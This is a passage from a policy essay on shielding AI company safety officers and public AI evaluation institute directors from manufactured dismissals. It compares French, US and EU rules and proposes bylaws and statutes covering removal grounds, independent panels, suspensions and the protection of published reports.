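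If the employer alleges serious misconduct, it can suspend the physician immediately. Under French Business Law's *Article R4623-20*, the employer then has ten days to consult the committee and another 48 hours to apply to the inspector. An independent official therefore receives the case within about twelve days. If the inspector refuses permission, the suspension ends.

A government answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, describes how inspectors handle requests to dismiss protected employees in general. They investigate strictly and hear both sides, whatever reason the employer gives, and can refuse permission if the employer did not follow proper procedure.

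French law also covers some ways an employer might try to avoid the rule. The committee must hear the physician before a negotiated exit, according to French Business Law's *Article R4623-18 of the French Labour Code*, and an employer that wants to end a fixed-term contract early or let it lapse must go to the inspector. If a minister or court later annuls the permission to dismiss, the physician has two months to ask for the old job or an equivalent one, and can claim compensation for the whole loss. But these articles concern the end of a contract, so they do not stop an employer from keeping the physician in post and cutting their staff.

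It is hard to tell how well the system works. In *Amendement no 15*, Dharréville, Brotherson and colleagues proposed extending it to occupational nurses, an idea from a 2018 parliamentary inquiry into industrial diseases. They evidently thought the protection was worth having, but the Assembly rejected the amendment.

An AI company has only one or a few safety officers, so an inspector would have very little extra work. The inspector would need security clearance and some technical help, but would need neither to check whether the company had treated other employees the same way. The main difficulty in the United States is political, because after *Trump v. Slaughter* an official with power to block a dismissal would probably have to answer to the President, who might favour the company or dislike the safety officer. American companies would do better to use a private investigator whom both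 sides trust.

### What AI companies have promised

The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which sets out how developers of general-purpose AI can comply with the EU's AI Act, has the most detailed rules on who is responsible for risk. A company can satisfy its main provision by making a board committee responsible for overseeing risk and at least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, responsible for monitoring it. That executive must not also run research or product development. The board must ensure that the people responsible for risk have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

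But the Code's section on these responsibilities does not specify who may dismiss the executive who monitors risk. It mentions not retaliating against people who give information to public authorities, but only as an example of a healthy culture. The Code is voluntary, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), though the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models since August 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the Code.

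GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic committed to appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer in the first version of its safety policy. Anthropic promised to maintain the position in the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. That promise does not protect the person in the position, because the company could dismiss one officer and appoint another. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, took on the role in 2024. A co-founder may be harder to remove than an ordinary employee, but having the chief science officer also serve as Responsible Scaling Officer would probably not fit the Code's separation of risk monitoring from research.

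Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body whose members hold no shares in the company. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request an external review of the company's risk reports, and it must approve the reviewers Anthropic selects, according to Anthropic (2026). That change does not give the Trust a say in the dismissal of a safety officer, but the Trust would be a natural choice for that role. The company also has a separate policy against retaliation, which it expanded in February 2026 with more ways to report breaches.

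OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework relies on a Safety Advisory Group. The company's leaders can accept or reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework also assigns reviews to internal councils instead of one officer. A group is harder to remove on a false charge than one person, since someone would have to find fault with several people. But executives can change a group's membership gradually, and outsiders may not notice.

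### A rule for an AI company

A company could adopt the following rule without waiting for a new law. It should put the rule in both its bylaws and the safety officer's contract, so that the officer can enforce it.

1. The company has one safety officer, who reports to the independent directors and has no responsibility for research, products or sales. An officer who acquires a conflicting role can keep the post by giving up that role.

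2. The independent directors appoint the officer for four years and set the pay, none of which depends on releasing a model.

3. Only a majority of the independent directors can remove the officer, and only for serious misconduct, incapacity, or repeated failure to do the job after a written warning. An unwelcome finding or a reorganisation is not a ground.

4. An outside investigator first decides whether the charge is true. The company and the officer choose the investigator together at the time of the appointment, before there is anything to argue about. The investigator hears the officer, reads the confidential files, and reports how the alleged fault came to light and how the company treated others who did the same. If the investigator does not find the charge proved, the officer stays.

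5. The independent directors can suspend the officer immediately on full pay, for up to 30 days. A deputy whom they approved in advance takes over. If the officer was assessing a model or had objected to its release, the company may not release it until the deputy has completed a review.

6. The company needs the same independent majority to agree a negotiated exit, transfer the officer or abolish the post. It also needs that majority to cut the officer's staff, computing power or access to models more deeply than it cuts other teams'.

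7. Within five working days of the officer's departure, the company gives the relevant regulator its reasons. The officer may send a separate account, and no severance agreement can prevent this.

8. If the company breaks the rule, it must offer the officer the post back and pay for the whole loss. Any change to the rule applies only to the next officer.

The ban on releasing a model during a suspension probably does the most to discourage a pretext. An executive in a hurry to release a model gains nothing by accusing the safety officer, because the deputy still has to review the model. The ban could also tempt an officer who expects dismissal to object to everything, but the deputy could withdraw a baseless objection within days.

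Cuts to the officer's resources are harder to detect than a dismissal. Companies that follow the EU's Code must already tell the AI Office what access and resources their internal evaluation teams had. If the AI Office compares successive reports, it may notice if a team lost half its computing power after a failed test.

A private rule has weaknesses that a statute could avoid. Courts are often reluctant to make a company take back a senior employee just because a contract requires it, and having to pay compensation hardly deters a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A legislature could give AI safety officers a right to return to their jobs, as France has done for occupational physicians.

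The rule also depends on directors who can resist the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days and most of the directors who had removed him left. After that, directors may hesitate to side with a safety officer against him. Google DeepMind belongs to a larger company, so that company's independent directors would have to take on the role. The US fund rule has a similar gap because some trusts have no board. Their underwriter or depositor approves the compliance chief's removal instead, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2021).

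### The case for letting executives choose

A chief executive could object that senior people must trust one another. The safety officer knows what unreleased models can do and where the company's security is weak, and could do great damage by leaking either. An officer whom the chief executive distrusts may also learn less, because colleagues will stop inviting them to decision-making meetings. A well-protected officer who is shut out in this way could be less useful than an unprotected one who is kept informed. The SEC considered this loss of information when it let advisers employ the compliance chiefs who oversee them.

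The danger of leaks is a good reason for immediate suspension, which the rule allows, but a much weaker one for letting the chief executive decide alone whether a leak took place. If the officer did leak secrets, the investigator can confirm it within weeks.

Loss of trust is harder to handle as a ground for dismissal. A company needs to trust its safety officer to be honest and keep secrets, but a chief executive may also want someone who won't cause trouble, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which kind of trust has been lost. Under the fund rule, the directors can remove a compliance chief they have lost confidence in, and the adviser's opinion does not decide the matter. American funds have operated under this rule for more than twenty years. But neither funds nor banks have to prove misconduct, so their experience supports requiring board approval more than it supports restricting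 dismissal to a fixed list of grounds. Germany does set strict grounds for dismissing data protection officers, but they are rarely as central to a business as a safety officer is to an AI company.

The list of grounds also makes it hard to remove an honest officer with poor judgement, who might raise the alarm about every model. The company can reduce this problem by letting the independent directors overrule the officer once a review is complete, as long as they send their reasons to the regulator. The company can then release the model without dismissing the officer, which also removes much of the motive for inventing a charge. If the officer's judgement is merely mediocre, the company may have to wait for the four-year term to end.

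## How should an AI evaluation institute be built to withstand a manufactured dismissal?

The minister in the invented example got his way because he alone chose the charge, judged whether it was true, dismissed the director and could replace her with anyone he liked. A law for a public AI evaluation institute can give most of these powers to other people. How many it can reassign depends on the country's constitution and, in the United States, on where in the government the institute is placed.

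### When may the minister dismiss the director?

The law should begin with a closed list of job-related causes for dismissal: permanent incapacity, serious misconduct, a hidden financial interest in a company the institute tests, and repeated failure to run tests properly after a written warning. It should leave out "inefficiency". The Supreme Court majority in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) called inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance "very broad" terms that could cover many "actual or perceived transgressions of the legislative will". Justice Stevens thought judges should presume that politicians would not use listed causes as pretexts, noting that President Roosevelt never claimed a listed cause when he dismissed William Humphrey. But President Trump did state a cause when he dismissed Lisa Cook.

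The law should also state that no other ground for dismissal counts, even if that seems obvious. The 1921 law on the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, included the words "for no other cause and in no other manner". According to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 31*, Congress dropped them as surplus when it tidied up the statute in 1982, though the new text kept the word "only". Four years later, the majority in *Bowsher* treated it as arguable that the law allowed no other grounds.

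A closed list of grounds for dismissal gives a director little protection if a minister can search her whole life for something that fits it. The accusation against Cook concerned mortgages from before she joined the Federal Reserve. A new director should declare her finances and past disputes to whoever appoints her, and nothing she declares should later count as cause. Other private or earlier conduct should count only if she hid it and it casts serious doubt on her honesty. Minor faults in office could expire after two years. The minister should also have to bring a charge within, say, 60 days of learning the facts, a looser version of Germany's two-week rule, so that he cannot hold back a charge until he dislikes one of her reports.

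These limits make a wide search much less useful. In the earlier illustration, forty searches with a 5% chance each had an 87% chance of finding a usable fault. If only eight of the forty concern conduct that the law still allows as a ground, the chance falls to

1 − 0.95^8 ≈ 0.34, or about 34%.

If only one in ten of those faults is serious enough, it falls again, to about 4%. The limits will occasionally protect someone who did something shabby years ago, but that seems acceptable.

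The minister should then have to put the charge in writing and attach the evidence. A good model is the rule for removing the inspector general of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office that the Comptroller General runs. The Comptroller General must send Congress detailed reasons 30 days before the removal. If anyone has investigated the inspector general over the matter, the letter must name the investigators and include any findings. For an AI institute, the charge should also state who began the inquiry, on what date, and how many other officials it covered. A minister who had ordered forty searches would then have to disclose them or lie in a document that his own staff could contradict.

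Somebody other than the minister has to decide whether the charge is true, or the hearing will protect the director no better than one before a committee of inquiry made up of the minister's own officials. Under a US statute published on govinfo, the government's online archive of laws, only a majority of the other members can remove a member of the board that hears GAO employees' appeals, and only for a listed cause and after notice. This keeps politicians out, but colleagues may protect a friend or get rid of a rival. An institute with a single director would do better with an outside panel. The legislature could approve a list of retired judges, auditors and engineers with security clearance, and a court clerk could draw three names by lot when a charge arrives. The minister could dismiss the director only if the panel found the charge proved.

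The ministry should have to prove its charge against a director by clear and convincing evidence, whatever the time of year. For lesser faults, it should also have to prove to the same standard that it would have dismissed a director who had reported nothing unwelcome. A dismissal soon after an adverse finding deserves extra suspicion, but a year-round rule is easier to apply than one that raises the standard of proof for 90 days after each failed test. At an institute where four models a year fail, evenly spaced, the higher standard would already apply on 360 days out of 365. The minister could wait out the 90 days if failures were rare.

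Proof of grave misconduct, such as selling access to unreleased models, should be enough to dismiss a director. A minister who is furious about a report may then occasionally get the dismissal he wanted. But the director did commit the misconduct, and the report and the institute's other work can survive her departure if the law protects them separately.

The director should stay in post until the panel has ruled, except in an emergency. Otherwise she can win her case and still lose her job, as András Jóri did in Hungary. A 45-day deadline for the panel would limit how long a guilty director could stay.

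Finally, a president who loses in court can often dismiss the same person again by following the proper procedure, as the judges accepted in both the inspectors general's case and Cook's. The law should therefore make any dismissal without the panel's finding void, so that the office never becomes vacant. Anyone who does the job during a lawsuit should be only an acting director. Hungary argued that it could not restore Jóri without dismissing his successor early, and this rule would remove that excuse. A court should add any time the director lost to the end of her term.

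A complete ban on second attempts at dismissal would go too far, since an official's missed deadline might let a dishonest director keep her job. The ministry could have one chance to repair a faulty procedure. After that, any new charge should rest on facts that the ministry could not reasonably have found the first time.

### Protecting the institute's work

A minister who cannot dismiss the director may try to cut the institute's funding or silence it instead. The legislature should set its budget for several years and release each year's money on the first day of that year. Early release matters in the United States because the executive sometimes withholds money that Congress has approved. In September 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that Trump had illegally cancelled $810 million of spending, according to *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO* (Krawzak,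 2026).

A levy on AI companies could also fund the institute, as long as no company pays its own evaluator directly. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a paper on outside bodies that check AI companies, discusses separating payment from evaluation by collecting money in a fund and distributing it to qualified evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that payment should not depend on the result.

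A named deputy should take over automatically if the director leaves. Under GAO's rule, the deputy acts when the top post is vacant, and if there is no deputy, an employee the Comptroller General chose in advance takes over. By contrast, the President can choose an acting inspector general from any inspector general's office. The director of an AI institute should choose the deputy, with the panel's approval, and the deputy should have the same protection from dismissal as the director. Because an ambitious deputy might help a minister push the director out, the law should bar the deputy from becoming the next permanent director.

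Automatic succession keeps the office working, but it also lets politicians put off choosing a new head. After the post of Comptroller General fell vacant in 1996, the Senate took more than two years to confirm a successor. Orice Williams Brown has led GAO as acting Comptroller General since the end of 2025.

The director should serve a single term, like the Comptroller General, who serves 15 years and cannot be reappointed. Under the U.S. Code, a Comptroller General who completes the term receives a pension for life equal to their final pay, and so has less reason to please a future employer. Fifteen years seems too long for an AI institute, because the field changes so fast that a director could be out of date for most of the term. Seven years would fit the Venice Commission's advice for ombudsmen. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors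 and the companies they audit. The institute would probably have to pay a salary during that period to a director who could earn far more at an AI company.

No superior should be able to block a report. The institute could set the publication date before it runs a test, and send the results to the minister, the legislature and the other evaluators at the same time. A security official might have 14 days to remove details that would help an attacker, but could not remove the fact that the model failed. The institute should publish the number of removals and let the panel read the full text. A ministry could still abuse this exception, but only to remove individual passages.

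Quorum rules, which set the minimum number of members a board needs to act, could support this. After *Slaughter*, the Congressional Research Service listed them, along with supermajority voting rules, among the options Congress still has for limiting presidential influence. The National Transportation Safety Board already has a quorum rule. Under such a rule, the Senate can stop an agency from acting by refusing to confirm new members, though the agency may then act slowly or not at all.

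An ordinary quorum rule could let a president stop an AI institute's reports by dismissing members until too few remained to approve one. The quorum should instead apply to withholding a report. If four of five members had to agree to delay publication, a board emptied by dismissals could not delay a report.

Several evaluators should have the same access to each model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access and in what form, and that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. It cites calls for legal protection for such research, known as a safe harbour. If evaluators had a legal right of access, a university laboratory or a foreign institute could repeat a test after the director was dismissed.

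Suppose a government uses three evaluators and has a 20% chance of silencing any one of them after a bad result. If the chances are independent, it has only a 0.8% chance of silencing all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). They will not be independent if the same minister pays all three. Using more evaluators also creates more places where secrets can leak. If each has a 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak among the three is about 6%. A government could limit this risk by bringing the evaluators to a secure site instead of sending them copies of the model.

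The rules should also cover removal through forced resignation or reorganization. A director who resigns should have a week to withdraw her resignation after speaking privately to the panel, in case somebody threatened her. If the government merges or renames the institute, she should finish her term in whichever body takes over its tasks, as the EU's Court of Justice thought Jóri should have done.

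| Removal route | Main safeguards | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invented charge | Written evidence and a neutral panel | A good forgery convinces the panel |
| Trivial or old fault | Closed list, time limits, comparison with others | The panel misjudges what is serious |
| Dismissal before anyone checks the facts | Right to stay in post | A guilty director stays for some weeks |
| Second attempt after a defeat | New facts required, lost time added to the term | The minister finds new facts |
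| Forced resignation | A week to withdraw, private talk with the panel | She fears the publicity more than losing the job |
| Non-renewal | Single term with a pension | She still wants a job in the industry |
| Budget cut | Several years' budget, paid in advance | The legislature cuts the next one |
| Loss of access | Legal right of access, several evaluators | The company delays until after release |
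| Suppressed report | Automatic publication | Officials overuse the security exception |
| Transfer, merger or abolition | Director keeps her post in the new body | The legislature ends the tasks as well |
| Friendly replacement | Protected deputy, independent shortlist | The government ignores the shortlist |

### The director's case under a weak and a strong design

Suppose first that the law only gives the director a renewable five-year term and lets the minister remove her "for cause". She sends him the report of the failed test for clearance. Two weeks later an official accuses her of claiming the same train fare twice three years earlier. The minister locks her out of her office that afternoon and gives her three days to reply, but she cannot open her expense records because he has closed her account. On the fourth day he dismisses her. An acting director he picks withdraws the report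 "for further checks", and the company releases the model the following month. Ten months later a court rules that she should have had a proper chance to answer. The minister sends her the same charge with a longer deadline and dismisses her again. She receives some back pay, and the public never reads the report.

Under the stronger design, the legislature and two other evaluators receive the results when the minister does, and the results are published on day 30. The official makes the accusation on day 14. The minister has to state in the written charge who found the second claim and how. The panel rejects the charge within days, because one train fare from three years ago is too minor and too old to be grounds for dismissal. The panel does not have to decide whether the claim was forged or whether she had repaid the money.

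The minister might respond by accusing the institute's head of filing dozens of false expense claims. She keeps working, but the ministry has the accounts office approve her spending. The report comes out on day 30, and the panel hears the case by day 59. If somebody forged the ledger, its original files and the railway's records may show it. The panel finds against her if she did file the false claims, the amounts are large, and auditors began their review before the test. The minister may then dismiss her, in which case her deputy takes over the next morning.

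The mixed case is harder. She did make false claims, but they were small, and the minister would have ignored them if the model had passed. The panel can ask how the ministry treated other senior officials who made similar claims. If it only made them repay the money, she repays it too and stays, but if it dismissed them, she goes. The minister gains little in any of these cases, because the report is already public and he cannot choose who runs the institute next. That should make him less likely to look for a charge.

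### Suspending the director in an emergency

A director who is selling secrets cannot keep her password for 45 days while a panel deliberates. The law could allow a quick suspension on these terms:

1. The minister may bar the director from named systems at once, but only to stop immediate harm such as a leak or the destruction of evidence. He must send the panel a written charge within 24 hours.

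2. Within three days, one panel member decides whether there are reasonable grounds for the suspension. If the member finds none, or the deadline passes, her access returns.

3. A suspension lasts at most 30 days, on full pay. The deputy takes over, and all tests and publication dates stay as they were.

4. The panel keeps a sealed copy of her files and opens only the parts that the charge concerns.

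5. The minister may not suspend her again on the same facts.

The panel member needs less proof than a dismissal would require because the director has not lost her job.

A minister could abuse this by barring her for three days just as a company releases a model, when journalists most want to question her. He could also suspend her repeatedly, citing slightly different facts each month, as the EU's Court of Justice feared in the Latvian case. If the panel rejects two suspensions in a year, he should therefore need its approval before imposing another. The fourth rule prevents him from using a suspension as an excuse to search years of her emails for stronger grounds to dismiss her.

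Damage to her reputation is harder to prevent. News that she is under investigation for a security breach will attract attention, and companies that failed her tests will repeat it. The panel could publish its reasons whenever it rejects a charge, but fewer people will read them than read the accusation. If the evidence is secret, a lawyer with security clearance could examine it for her, but might not be able to ask her about the details.

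### Where should the institute sit?

An executive agency can have the widest powers, but its director would be the easiest to dismiss. Congress could let the agency license AI models or block their release, but under the *Slaughter* test the President could then almost certainly dismiss the director at will, whatever a panel found. If Congress included for-cause protection anyway, a court would probably strike down the protection and leave the powers in place. The Supreme Court noted in *Slaughter* that it had done this with similar laws before.

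An AI law could provide that if the director's protection from removal and the power to block models cannot legally go together, the director keeps the protection and the power passes to the Commerce Secretary. The budget law in *Bowsher* similarly contained a fallback procedure in case a court rejected the main one, and the Court used it instead of changing how Congress could remove the Comptroller General. No court has ruled on such a clause for an evaluation body, and it would help only if the director's remaining work was not executive.

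The legislative branch offers much better protection against a president. Congress can remove a Comptroller General by impeachment or by joint resolution. A joint resolution requires notice, a chance of a hearing, and grounds of permanent disability, inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance, a felony or "conduct involving moral turpitude". The President cannot dismiss a Comptroller General, but can veto a joint resolution to remove one. Justice Stevens wrote in 1986 that there was no evidence that Congress had ever removed, or threatened to remove, a Comptroller General for reasons of policy.

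In *Bowsher*, the Court held that Congress cannot give the execution of the laws to an officer it can remove. It quoted a lower court's remark that an officer must fear and obey only "the authority that can remove him". An AI institute in the legislative branch could therefore test models, publish the results and advise Congress. It could not license models or fine companies, and its tests could not automatically block a release. It is unclear whether the institute could force a company to hand over a model, so a congressional committee might have to issue the demand.

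GAO also shows how a government can try to take over a well-protected office without dismissing anyone. On 16 November 2026 Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a senior official in the White House budget office, as Comptroller General. GAO has repeatedly accused the administration of illegally withholding money, and the head of the budget office, Russ Vought, has called GAO "hyper partisan". By law, a commission of congressional leaders from both parties must recommend at least three candidates. *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down* (Krawzak, 2026) reports that Republican leaders skipped the commission's deliberations. Committee staff gave some Democratic offices until eight the next morning to suggest names. Senator Rand Paul replied that Democrats had known about the vacancy for months, and that in the last search each party had sent its own list.

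Heckman (2026) reports in *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee as Senate tees up year-end confirmation* that a Senate committee had advanced Ueland's nomination by 1 December. But Anderson (2026) reports in *GAO Watchdog* that Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, objected to including Ueland in a group vote, and that Senate leaders left Ueland out of the package they hope to confirm before the session ends. Ueland knows the budget well and might be an honest auditor. If he weren't, the rules that protect the Comptroller General from a president would keep him in office for 15 years.

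The appointment matters more when a director is hard to dismiss. Congress could require the President to choose from the commission's list, though a court might find that this interferes with his constitutional power to nominate. For an institute that only tests and reports, Congress could avoid the problem by appointing the director itself, as it does at the Congressional Budget Office.

A state could give an evaluator both strong powers and strong protection from dismissal, because the President cannot dismiss state officials and *Slaughter* does not apply to them. California could in principle let a protected official block a model's release within the state, if its constitution allowed this. But Congress could override the law, a company could argue that the state was regulating the whole country's trade, and federal agencies might refuse to share classified information about threats.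 A governor may also want to remove an evaluator, especially if the companies being tested pay a large share of the state's taxes.

The President also has no power to dismiss anyone at a private nonprofit. In *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court cited the Boy Scouts of America and Georgetown University as bodies that Congress chartered but nobody would expect to hold executive power. Congress could charter an evaluator in the same way, with the panel and the single term in its founding rules. It could test models and publish results under contracts with companies. But if the law barred companies from releasing models without its approval, a court would probably decide that it was using government power. It would also depend on companies' goodwill until Congress gave it a right of access. Many experts on advanced AI own shares in the companies that build it, as *Frontier AI Auditing* points out,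 so the nonprofit would need a public register of conflicts of interest.

An international body would not answer to any single government, but a powerful member can still organise a dismissal. In 2002 the United States accused José Bustani, the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, of mismanagement and led a campaign to remove him. He said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the organisation, which might have complicated the case for war. The member states voted him out. The following year the International Labour Organization's administrative tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages, but his successor was already in office. An international AI evaluator could publish results and advise governments, but Congress would have to pass a law before its findings could bind American companies.

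Under current US law, Congress cannot safely give a federal official both the power to block models and full protection from dismissal unless the Constitution is amended or the Supreme Court changes its mind. Other countries have more freedom. The British Parliament could enact the whole design, though a later majority could repeal it. In the EU, the Court of Justice could enforce such rules if EU law contained them.

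The best American arrangement is probably to separate testing models from deciding whether to block them. A protected institute in the legislative branch would test models and publish the results, and a nonprofit and a state body would have the same access. An executive official the President can dismiss would decide whether to block a model. The President could replace that official over a decision he disliked, but voters could still read the test results and judge whether the President was right.

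### Objections

These rules could keep an incompetent director in office. The list of causes allows removal for repeated failure after a written warning, and if two other laboratories with the same access repeat her tests and get very different results, the panel has stronger evidence of failure than the minister's opinion. A mediocre director would probably stay until her term ended. Seven years of mediocre testing is a drawback, but the government can publish its own assessment of a model whenever it disagrees with hers.

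The rules could also protect a director who favours the companies she tests. Conflict registers and cooling-off periods help against financial conflicts of interest, but not against a director's sincere belief that her former colleagues do nothing wrong. A favourable report is not misconduct, so the panel could not remove her for it, and should not be able to. Other evaluators are a better safeguard here than any dismissal rule, because they can publish the failures she missed.

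A leak is the most urgent danger, and the emergency suspension deals with most of it. No procedure can recover secrets that a director copied before anyone suspected her, and neither can removal at will.

A government may also object that it cannot wait for a panel during a crisis. But it very rarely needs to dismiss the institute's director, even when it must overrule her finding quickly. Suppose the institute reports a dangerous flaw in a model that hospitals rely on, and ministers think that switching it off would kill more patients than leaving it on. They can overrule the institute openly, as Canada's Parliament overruled the nuclear regulator at Chalk River, and they don't have to dismiss the director to do so.

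The strongest objection is that a determined executive will ignore these protections, as Trump ignored the notice rule when he dismissed the inspectors general. The law can make this harder by placing duties on people other than the minister. Payroll staff would have to keep paying the director, and technicians would have to keep her account open, until they received the panel's finding. Some of them would obey the minister anyway, out of loyalty or fear for their jobs.

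Courts can help if judges act quickly and the government obeys them. If the legislature sides with the minister, it can repeal the law, but by then the other evaluators would have had the failed test for weeks, and any of them could publish it.
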